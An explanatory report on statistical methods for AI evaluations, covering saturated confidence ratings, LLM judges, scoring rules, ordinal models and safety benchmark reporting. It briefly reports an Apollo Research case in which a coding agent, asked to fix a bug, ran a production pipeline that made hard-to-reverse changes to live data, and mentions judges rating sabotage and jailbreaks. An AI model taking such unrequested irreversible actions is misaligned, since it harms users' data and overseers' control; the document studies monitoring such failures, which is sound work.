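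The pattern persists in later models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Most frequent rating | Share of answers with that rating | Share with the three most frequent ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 78% |
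| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 81% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 72% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 76% |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common rating was 100. When it gave that rating, it was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for all its answers, so a user could learn almost nothing from the rating about whether an answer was right.

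Small models' confidence ratings cluster even more heavily at the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven open models on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7 percent of their confidence ratings were 95 or higher, and two of the models never gave a rating below 50.

Models seem most overconfident on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence with the confidence implied by the probabilities a model assigns to its answer tokens. On questions the models mostly got wrong, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token-based figure. On easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, and sometimes better.

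### What 70 tied ratings cost

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and rates 70 of its answers at 100. Its other 30 ratings vary and average 80. Twenty answers are wrong, ten in each group.

A reviewer has time to check 50 of 100 answers. She starts with the 30 lower-rated ones and finds ten mistakes. The other 70 all have the same rating, so she has to pick 20 of them at random and can expect to find about three more mistakes. A rating threshold can send her those 30 answers or all 100, but no number in between.

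Researchers often use the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Even if the 30 lower ratings in this example were in perfect order, the AUROC would be at most 0.69, because so many right and wrong answers are tied at 100.

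(The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a maximum of about 0.57, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. They averaged their results over three datasets, which could explain part of the discrepancy but probably not all of it.)

The average rating in the example is 94. If the next version of the model rates seven of the 70 answers at 50 instead of 100, the average falls to 90.5. That looks like a general loss of confidence, although 93 of the 100 ratings are unchanged. The average would fall by the same amount if all 30 lower ratings dropped by about 12 points. If the model became more confident in those 70 answers, the average wouldn't change, because they are already rated 100.

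A developer can correct the ratings afterwards by replacing every 100 with 86, the percentage of those answers that were right. This fixes the overconfidence on average, but the 70 answers remain tied. Cacioli argues that, for the small models, rescaling cannot recover an order that the ratings never contained.

### Calibration and scoring rules

A model is calibrated if the answers it rates at 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error was 0.15 in Dai and Wang's tests, and nearly all of it came from answers rated at 100 percent.

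Low calibration error does not make ratings useful. As Shrivastava and colleagues point out, a model that is right half the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 has perfect calibration, but no one can use its ratings to tell which answers are wrong.

A scoring rule grades each rating against the outcome, with lower scores being better. For a confidence of c, the two common rules are:

Brier score = (1 − c)² if the answer is right, c² if it is wrong

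log score = −log(c) if the answer is right, −log(1 − c) if it is wrong.

This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 1, unlike the multiple-choice version in the dispute over emergent abilities. The table gives both scores for a wrong answer.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

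When a claim is false, raising the confidence in it from 0.99 to 0.9999 barely changes the Brier score, which is already close to its maximum, but doubles the log score. Someone who acts on the rating may care a great deal about the change in confidence, because 0.99 implies being wrong once in 100 times and 0.9999 implies being wrong once in 10,000.

Both rules reward an honest rating. If the answer is right with probability q, the slope of the expected score with respect to c is

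Brier: 2(c − q)

log: (c − q)/(c(1 − c)).

Each expected score is lowest when c equals q, where its slope is zero. The log score's slope has c(1 − c) in its denominator, which shrinks toward zero at both ends, so the penalty for a small exaggeration grows there. If a model is right 99 percent of the time but states 99.99 percent confidence, its expected Brier score is 1 percent worse than if it had stated 99 percent, and its expected log score is 65 percent worse.

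A single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1, or a right answer with a confidence of exactly 0, makes the average log score infinite, however good the other answers are. In the example with 100 answers, ten wrong ones have a rating of 100, which is a confidence of 1. An analyst can cap confidence just below 1, but the cap then determines much of the result. The ten mistakes add 0.46 to the average log score with a cap of 0.99, 0.92 with a cap of 0.9999 and 1.38 with a cap of 0.999999. On a scale of whole numbers, 100 could reasonably stand for anything above 99.5, so a cap of about 0.9975 is easier to defend than 0.9999 or 0.999999.

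### Judges that use only a few levels

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models separately rate a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, two of the judges gave even the rejected responses an average rating between 7 and 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave both responses the same rating in about 43 percent of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B in 69 percent.

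Those judges rated general quality, whereas Bloom, an Anthropic tool for testing alignment, uses a judge to rate how strongly a transcript shows a behavior such as sabotage. Ratings run from 1 to 10, and a transcript rated 7 or more counts as a case of the behavior. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings with human labels on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale and less consistently in the middle, near the cutoff. Extreme ratings can therefore be the most trustworthy when the cases are clear.

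Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can affect which sessions a cutoff flags. Sixteen models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference rating was 8, but the seven judges that Apollo Research describes gave ratings from 2 to 7. With a cutoff of 7, three of the seven would have flagged the session. The reference ratings also came from language models, so the results are stronger evidence that the judges disagree than of which judge is right.

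*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale rather than bunching their ratings at the top. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 15 essays from the Thai bar exam and gave every one either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written explanations were coherent, so the problem was in converting its assessment into a number.

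### Errors from averaging ratings

Judge ratings are ordinal, so a 9 is worse than an 8, but the gap between them may not equal the gap between 1 and 2. Researchers still average these ratings. For example, the testing program Petri takes the mean of a judge's ratings over repeated runs by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*.

Psychologists also treat ratings as if they were measurements with equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles in three leading journals that mentioned Likert scales (ratings such as 1 to 5 for agreement). Every article that analysed ordinal data did this. *Ordinal Models*, a teaching page on the subject, gives the number of articles as 68. Liddell and Kruschke showed that the practice can show differences that don't exist, hide real ones and reverse the order of two groups.

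All three errors can occur in an invented example where the harmfulness of each model's answers follows a bell curve on a hidden scale. A judge rounds each value to the nearest whole number from 1 to 5, so everything above 4.5 gets a 5 and everything below 1.5 gets a 1.

| Model | Hidden average | Standard deviation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 1 | 4.3 |
| B | 4.5 | 3 | 3.7 |
| C | 5.0 | 3 | 3.9 |
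| D | 6.0 | 3 | 4.3 |

A and B are equally harmful on average, but their average ratings differ. A and D have the same average rating, although D is far more harmful. C is more harmful than A but has a lower average rating. The scale can't rate the worst answers from B, C and D above 5, while their mild answers lower their averages. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal measurements does not solve the problem.

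They recommend an ordered-probit model, which estimates the hidden curve and the thresholds between ratings together. The probability of rating k is

P(k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ),

where μ and σ are the hidden average and standard deviation, τₖ is the threshold between ratings k and k + 1, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With enough ratings, an analyst who fits this to the example can recover the correct order, because B's ratings include many more 1s and 2s than A's do. The fit must allow each model its own σ. A simpler version that gives all four the same spread could still get the order wrong.

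*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, that also estimates how severe each judge is. This keeps one LLM from outranking another only because its judge was more lenient. The correction shifts all of a judge's ratings by the same amount on the hidden scale, so it would not fully correct the ratings of some judges in Apollo Research's data, which rated mild failures too high and serious ones too low.

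Ordinal models can't distinguish AI systems that receive identical ratings. If two systems get the top rating of 5 on every answer, neither system's underlying quality has a finite best estimate, as with two perfect scorers in item response theory.

### Finer and shifted scales

Changing the scale in the prompt takes almost no effort. Dai and Wang tried five ranges, from 0–5 to 0–100, and measured metacognitive efficiency, which is 1 when a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as its performance on the task allows. All seven models in this comparison did best with 0–20. The gains over 0–100 were modest, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2.

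Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made the ratings less informative. Models still gave ratings near 100 instead of spreading them over the new range, and Gemini's efficiency fell to 0.58. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, 18 percent of Gemini's ratings were well outside the range. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* that shifted and narrow ranges caused some of the largest changes in judges' scores.

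Finer scales add less detail to judges' ratings than their number of levels suggests. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, calculate the effective number of levels as one divided by the probability that two random items get the same score. When three judges rated 15,406 responses, the 0–100 scale had 7 to 10 effective levels, compared with 3 to 4 for a 1–5 scale. In the example with 70 ratings of 100, the probability of a tie is about 0.49, so the 101-point scale has about two effective levels.

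Breaking ties helps only if the judge can tell the items apart. When Girrbach and colleagues expanded the rating scale from five levels to ten, InternLM2.5's ties fell from 69 to 34 percent of pairs. Its share of correctly ordered pairs rose by 17 points and its share of wrongly ordered pairs by 18, so the extra levels did no better than chance. For Llama 70B, the correct share rose by 11 points and the wrong share by only 4.

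Replacing numerical confidence ratings with verbal ones can fail too. When Cacioli gave seven small models ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the ratings no longer clustered at the top, but five of the models got fewer than 5 percent of the trivia questions right.

### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

Before a judge writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible rating. Suppose it gives one response a 60 percent chance of a 9 and a 40 percent chance of a 10, and another response a 60 percent chance of a 9 and a 40 percent chance of an 8. If the judge writes its most probable rating, both responses get a 9, but their probability-weighted average ratings differ, at 9.4 and 8.6.

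In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared a judge's most probable rating with the average of its possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The weighted average picked the better response more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied on 17 percent of response pairs, and the weighted average picked the better response in 72 percent of those ties. A 99-point scale did not reduce GPT-4o's ties.

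Asking the judge to reason first cut the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities by more than half and reduced the advantage of the weighted average from 4.0 to 2.3 points. When Girrbach and colleagues instead asked judges whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, most scores again clustered at the ends of the scale, close to 0 or 1.

Token probabilities are less useful for measuring confidence in facts. Xiong and colleagues report an example in which using them raised the AUROC from 0.522 to 0.605, which is not far above chance. A false sentence can consist entirely of likely words, as in their example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Many companies also don't give users access to these probabilities.

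An evaluator without that access can ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of answers that match the original one as the confidence. This measure has its own ceiling. If ten repetitions all match, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26 percent, by the method used earlier for zero failures. A model with a firm misconception will also reach the ceiling, because it will give the same wrong answer every time.

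Asking a judge to rate the same item again adds little when its ratings hardly vary. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models almost never changed their ratings when asked again. Apollo Research found that averaging repeated ratings from one judge cancels its random errors but leaves its bias, whereas averaging judges from different companies reduces both. The best single judge had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings and the best group of three had 0.92, though Apollo Research picked these groups using the same data.

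### Comparing answers in pairs

Shrivastava and colleagues avoided the scale altogether. They showed a model two questions with its own answers, asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly, and repeated this with many pairs. One way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which question i beats question j with probability

sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

The log-odds that question i beats question j are log(sᵢ) − log(sⱼ), so log(s) has no upper or lower limit. A penalty on extreme values keeps the score finite for a question that wins every comparison.

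The experiments covered five models and 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's accuracy when it could skip the questions it was least sure about, averaged over every possible number of skips. Pairwise comparison beat direct ratings by 3.5 percent on average and repeated sampling by 1.7 percent. The gains were largest for Llama 3.1 405B, but repeated sampling was slightly better for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pairwise comparison also needs many more queries than a single rating.

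Judges that compare two responses can favor one because of its position. Gondara and colleagues gave three judges 4,000 comparisons of a response with itself, so the correct verdict was always a tie. Two judges called a tie at least 95 percent of the time, but the third, Nemotron, did so only 42 percent of the time and usually favored the response shown first. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels this bias but requires twice as many comparisons.

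Comparisons also don't show how good or bad a response is in absolute terms. If every response in a batch is dangerous, one of them will still rank as the least harmful. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model is safe to release must include some responses of known severity in the comparisons.

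## Choosing a replacement for a score at its limit

When test scores bunch near 100 percent, an evaluator can convert them to another scale, measure something else, or write a harder test. Suppose one training method raises a model's refusal rate from 90 to 95 percent, and another raises a different model's from 98 to 99 percent.

| Measure | Question | 90 to 95% | 98 to 99% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
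| Percentage points | How far did the score rise? | 5 points | 1 point | Shrinks near the limits |
| Failure ratio | What share of the failures is left? | Half | Half | Hides how common failures are |
| Log-odds | How far did the model move on a scale without limits? | 0.75 | 0.70 | Infinite at 0 and 100% |
| Latent ability | How able is the model, given which items it passed? | 0.75 | 0.70 | Depends on a statistical model |
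| Failures per million uses | How many failures will people meet? | 50,000 fewer | 10,000 fewer | Needs data on real use |
| Average attempts to first failure | How much effort does a failure take? | 10, then 20 | 50, then 100 | Unknown if no attempt succeeds |
| Score on a harder test | How does the model handle harder cases? | 31%, then 49% | 71%, then 83% | Breaks the trend, and saturates in turn |

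The latent-ability row assumes identical items with a discrimination of 1, and the last row assumes items three log-odds units harder. The first method prevented five times as many failures as the second. Both methods improved the log-odds by about the same amount, but the first added a fifth as many extra attempts before the first failure as the second did.

### Counting failures to estimate harm

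If every failure does equal harm, expected harm is proportional to the number of failures. If both models also receive equal numbers of harmful requests, a developer that can use only one of the two methods should choose the first. If the second model receives ten times as many requests, the second method prevents twice as many failures as the first.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended combining failure rates with data on real use. They multiply the failure rate for each subject by its prevalence, the share of real user queries on that subject. The table applies this method to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries.

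| Subject | Refusal rate | Queries per million | Estimated failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7,900 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59,300 | 11,500 |

The failure rate for sexual content is about nine times the rate for self-harm, but its estimated number of failures is about a thousand times as high. Raising the refusal rate for sexual content by one percentage point would prevent about 590 failures per million queries, while halving self-harm failures would prevent about five.

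These estimates are rough because they assume that a benchmark's prompts are typical of what people ask on a subject, but benchmark writers tend to pick difficult or blatant requests. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that data like WildChat's are biased, and they offer the calculation as a guide to orders of magnitude.

The calculation also treats all failures as equally bad. For a full estimate of expected harm, Yu and colleagues multiply three factors:

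expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity.

A bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage than an explicit story, but it would have to be about a thousand times worse for those two rows to represent equal harm. No agreed scale exists for that comparison. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

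The severity of a failure can be so uncertain that measuring the failure rate more precisely hardly helps. In an example about copyright, Yu and colleagues start from a failure rate of 0.6 percent and estimate that a chatbot with 1,000 daily users would face roughly $10,000 a year in legal costs. They base that estimate on a typical court award of about $32,000, but they consider awards from $345 to $2.9 million.

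### Comparing training methods

A researcher comparing training methods should use a score that doesn't depend on how many people use each model. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers about suicide attempts in 12.5 percent of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health official would want to know about that difference, but it isn't evidence about which company trains its models better.

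The researcher needs a measure that can apply to models with different failure rates. If a method cuts one model's failure rate from 10 to 5 percent, the researcher can describe the effect as halving the failure rate, which gives a possible result for any model. A 5-point reduction is impossible for a model that fails 2 percent of the time, and multiplying that model's pass rate by 95/90 would raise it from 98 percent to about 103 percent.

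Medical researchers face the same choice when they combine trials whose patients had different risks. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for such reviews, that ratios are on average more consistent across trials than absolute differences. When a treatment is meant to prevent something bad, the ratio of bad outcomes is also more consistent than the ratio of good ones. That favours the failure ratio, although they conclude that no single measure is best in every case.

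A researcher can check whether AI training follows the same pattern by applying a method to several models. It won't always do so. For example, a patch against one popular jailbreak might lower every model's failure rate by one percentage point, taking one model from 10 to 9 percent and another from 2 to 1 percent. The failure ratio would make the same patch look minor on the first model and dramatic on the second.

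Near 100 percent, log-odds and the failure ratio lead to nearly the same conclusions, but they differ at lower scores. Halving failures adds about 0.7 log-odds units near 100 percent, but 1.8 when the score rises from 20 to 60 percent. An advantage of log-odds is that counting failures instead of successes changes only the sign. This matters for a dangerous-capability test near the floor, where a rise from 1 to 2 percent doubles the successes but leaves 99 percent of the failures. However, people misread log-odds. Tripling the odds takes a score from 50 to 75 percent, which increases successes by only half, and Deeks and colleagues cite many published cases of doctors and researchers mistaking odds ratios for ratios of risk.

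One recommendation is to analyse results as ratios and then convert them to absolute numbers for a stated starting risk. For example, a safety team could report that a method halves failures, and that this means 20,000 fewer failures per million harmful requests for a model that fails on 4 percent of them.

Near the ceiling, latent ability can seem to separate models better than it does. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimated abilities on six safety benchmarks. On 1,000 prompts from AnthropicRedTeam, 67 of 77 models scored above 95 percent, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models that scored 95.7 and 99.9 percent were nearly five units apart in estimated ability.

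But those scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, which are already 3.8 units apart in plain log-odds. Most of the separation therefore comes from changing the scale, and one more failure would lower the leading model's log-odds by about 0.7. The models' order barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 between abilities and plain scores on every benchmark. Item response theory is more useful when models have answered different items, provided that a single ability describes performance on the test. Stewart and colleagues found that this was not true of HarmBench.

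### How ratios exaggerate small changes

A fall from two failures per million uses to one is also a 50 percent reduction, but it prevents only one failure per million uses. The guideline *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* warns that people overinterpret relative effects when the outcome is rare, and asks medical researchers to report both absolute and relative effects. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8 to 20 percent of trials reported both.

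Ratios of small counts are also very noisy. If an old model fails 4 of 10,000 prompts and a new one fails 1, the new model looks four times as safe. The usual 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from 0.45 to 36, so the new model could fail about twice as often as the old one or far less often. If the counts were 400 and 100, the ratio would still be four, but the interval would run from about 3.2 to 5.0.

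Choosing the replacement measure before seeing the results removes the temptation to pick one that makes a model look good. An evaluator who chooses afterward can usually find such a measure. For example, a developer whose failure rate fell from 0.02 to 0.01 percent can report that it halved, while one whose rate rose from 0.01 to 0.02 percent can report an increase of only 0.01 percentage points.

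### Log-odds at exactly 0 or 100 percent

A model that passes every item has odds of n to 0, and the logarithm is infinite. The usual remedy is to add a small number, often 0.5, to both counts:

log-odds ≈ log((passes + 0.5)/(failures + 0.5)).

Other evaluators add a different number, or limit all scores to a range such as 0.1 to 99.9 percent.

| Correction | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
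|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Add 0.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Add 0.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Limit to 99.9% | 3.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

For the same results, the gain from 98 to 100 passes is 1.1 units with the first correction and 3.1 with the third. With any of the first three, lengthening an easy test from 100 to 1,000 items raises a perfect score by 2.3 units without any change in the model. Limiting the scores avoids that but restores the ceiling, since 99.9 and 99.99 percent become equal.

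Epoch AI limits scores in this way for its capabilities index because the distribution it fits can't produce exactly 0 or 1, according to its *Methodology*. To reduce the effect of this on the index, it includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, so that no model's place depends entirely on results near a limit.

Adding 0.5 to each failure count can reverse a comparison between tests of different sizes. Suppose a new model fails 0 of 100 prompts and an old one fails 2 of 1,000. After the correction, their failure rates are 0.50 and 0.25 percent, so the new model appears to fail twice as often. Efthimiou (2019) notes that a correction adjusted to the size of each group performs better, but that the choice of correction is still arbitrary and can affect the estimate.

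Adding 0.5 pulls the comparison toward no difference when the groups are the same size. *The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials* compared this fixed correction with less biased methods, and the odds ratios differed noticeably in about 30 percent of the medical meta-analyses.

An interval is better than any corrected number, provided it doesn't come from the ordinary formula for error bars. On a 20-question test of tool use, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that some models' ordinary error bars vanished and others ran past the limits of the scale. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For a perfect score, the 95 percent Wilson interval starts at

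n/(n + 3.84).

For a perfect score, the lower limit of the 95 percent Wilson interval is 96.3 percent on 100 items and 99.6 percent on 1,000. In log-odds, the interval for 100 items starts at about 3.3 and has no upper limit.

The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the results, fails when a score is perfect because every resample is perfect too. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 69 percent of the time with 15 pass-or-fail items and 91 percent with 100. Wilson intervals contained it 94 to 96 percent of the time.

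Repeated runs also complicate the standard error, because the right value depends on whether the score is meant to describe the tested requests or new ones of the same kind. Suppose a model answers 100 harmful requests ten times each, always refusing 98 of them and always complying with the other two. Treating the 1,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 points. That is too large for describing these 100 requests, since the model would score 98 percent every time. It is too small for predicting how the model handles new requests, because the repeats add no information and the standard error from 100 independent results is 1.4 points. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a study of coding tests in which the interval from pooling all runs was about twice as wide as it should have been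 for the tested items and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

### Joining an old test to a harder one

A harder test leaves room for models' scores to differ again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with those from the old test. If last year's model scored 95 percent on the old test and this year's scores 80 percent on the new one, a chart that plots them together shows a decline even if the newer model is better. Running some models on both tests helps show how the two sets of scores relate.

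| Model | Old test | New test | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 38% | 2.7 |
| B | 95% | 56% | 2.7 |
| C | Not run | 80% | – |

Models A and B show that the new test is 2.7 units harder. Model C's log-odds on the new test are 1.4, so on the old scale it stands at 4.1, equivalent to a score of about 98 percent. (This simple version assumes that the items within each test are equally difficult. With mixed items, the evaluator has to fit a model to the item-by-item results.)

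Testing companies routinely put scores from different versions of an exam on a common scale, so that a pupil's result doesn't depend on which version she sat. This is called linking or equating, and it requires anchors, which are either items that appear in both versions or people who take both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that people can rarely answer every item, so the sets of anchors in human testing are small or unreliable. An AI model can take both tests in full, and it doesn't get tired or remember the first one.

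Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the work behind Epoch AI's index, joined 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The link between the old and new tests is only as reliable as the scores used to estimate it. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models were still on the flat part of the curve there. If model A passes 1 of 200 items on a new test, one more lucky pass moves the estimated gap between the tests by 0.7 units. An evaluator should therefore introduce the harder test before the old one saturates, while some models still score in the middle of both.

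Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built a refusal scale that evaluators can extend as models improve. They estimated the difficulty of 293 harmful requests by running nine reference models 40 times on each. Evaluators first test a new model on these requests. If its ability is outside the range of the reference models, a program combines requests with known jailbreak techniques until it finds items that the new model passes about half the time. The reference models then run on the new items too, and the difficulty estimates for the original requests stay fixed.

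The model Falcon-H1R-7B scored 3.60 on the original items, far above the best reference model's 1.05. After the program added 47 usable items, the estimate fell to 3.28. The best reference model should pass items that difficult only about 10 percent of the time, and the weakest less than 2 percent, so the link depends on scores near the floor. Adding a stronger reference model would make the link more reliable. Wang and colleagues also keep a separate scale for over-refusal, where Falcon scored below all nine reference models, because a single combined score would have hidden how strict Falcon is.

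Shared items must also keep the same difficulty. Suppose developers have trained on the old public items, raising a new model's score on them from 70 to 90 percent without making it safer on anything else. Linking the tests through these items would overestimate both the model's ability and the new items' difficulty by 1.35 units. Evaluators can check for items whose difficulty has changed. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does this for versions of a test in different languages. It uses the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors, then looks for other items that behave differently. The same check would work between an old and a new safety test.

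In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR kept most of its old tasks, added longer ones and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Time horizons from the two task sets may not be safe to mix, even though both are in minutes of human work.

| Tasks used | GPT-4 (November 2023) | GPT-5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old set for both | 8.5 minutes | 138 minutes | 16-fold |
| New set for both | 3.6 minutes | 214 minutes | 59-fold |
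| Old set for GPT-4, new set for GPT-5 | 8.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 25-fold |

The individual estimates are uncertain (GPT-4's new interval runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes). The overall trend changed less than they did, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Rerunning old models makes the comparison fair, but the trend may still differ from the earlier one. METR published both sets of estimates, so readers can see how much of the change came from the test.

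METR also changed the software that runs its tests. To separate the two changes, it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software, and each model's horizon hardly differed between the two.

### What safety benchmarks report now

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79 percent) use a pass rate as their main or only measure. Nearly all mention uncertainty, but typically as a disclaimer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review that found a similar pattern in AI benchmarks generally, with only 16 percent of 445 articles using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

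Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability of unsafe behavior, because it describes only the prompts in the test. They also want evaluators to justify severity levels, quantify uncertainty and add safety margins, as engineers do for bridges. This advice is sensible, but their suggestion to treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use doesn't suit tests made of difficult prompts. On OpenAI's hate benchmark, for example, GPT-5.4 Thinking's failure rate was over a hundred times the estimate for ordinary conversations.

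*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), describes better statistics, based on models that estimate the difficulty of each item and show how much of the variation in scores comes from different sources. A simpler step that would also help a great deal is to report the event rate in each group and one measure of effect. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* argues that these can give readers the full picture.

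A safety claim based on a score near 0 or 100 percent should report:

- the number of failures and attempts for each model, with item-by-item results where publishing them is safe;
- a Wilson or Bayesian interval, and whether it applies to the same prompts or to new ones;
- the failure ratio and the absolute change, for example "from 20 to 10 failures per 1,000";
- the number of attempts per prompt, or the time and money attackers spent, fixed before the test;
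- how often the grader misses unsafe answers and flags safe ones;
- the over-refusal rate of the same version of the model;
- the score of at least one older model on the same version of the test;
- for any claim about harm, the expected number of relevant requests and the assumed severity of a failure.
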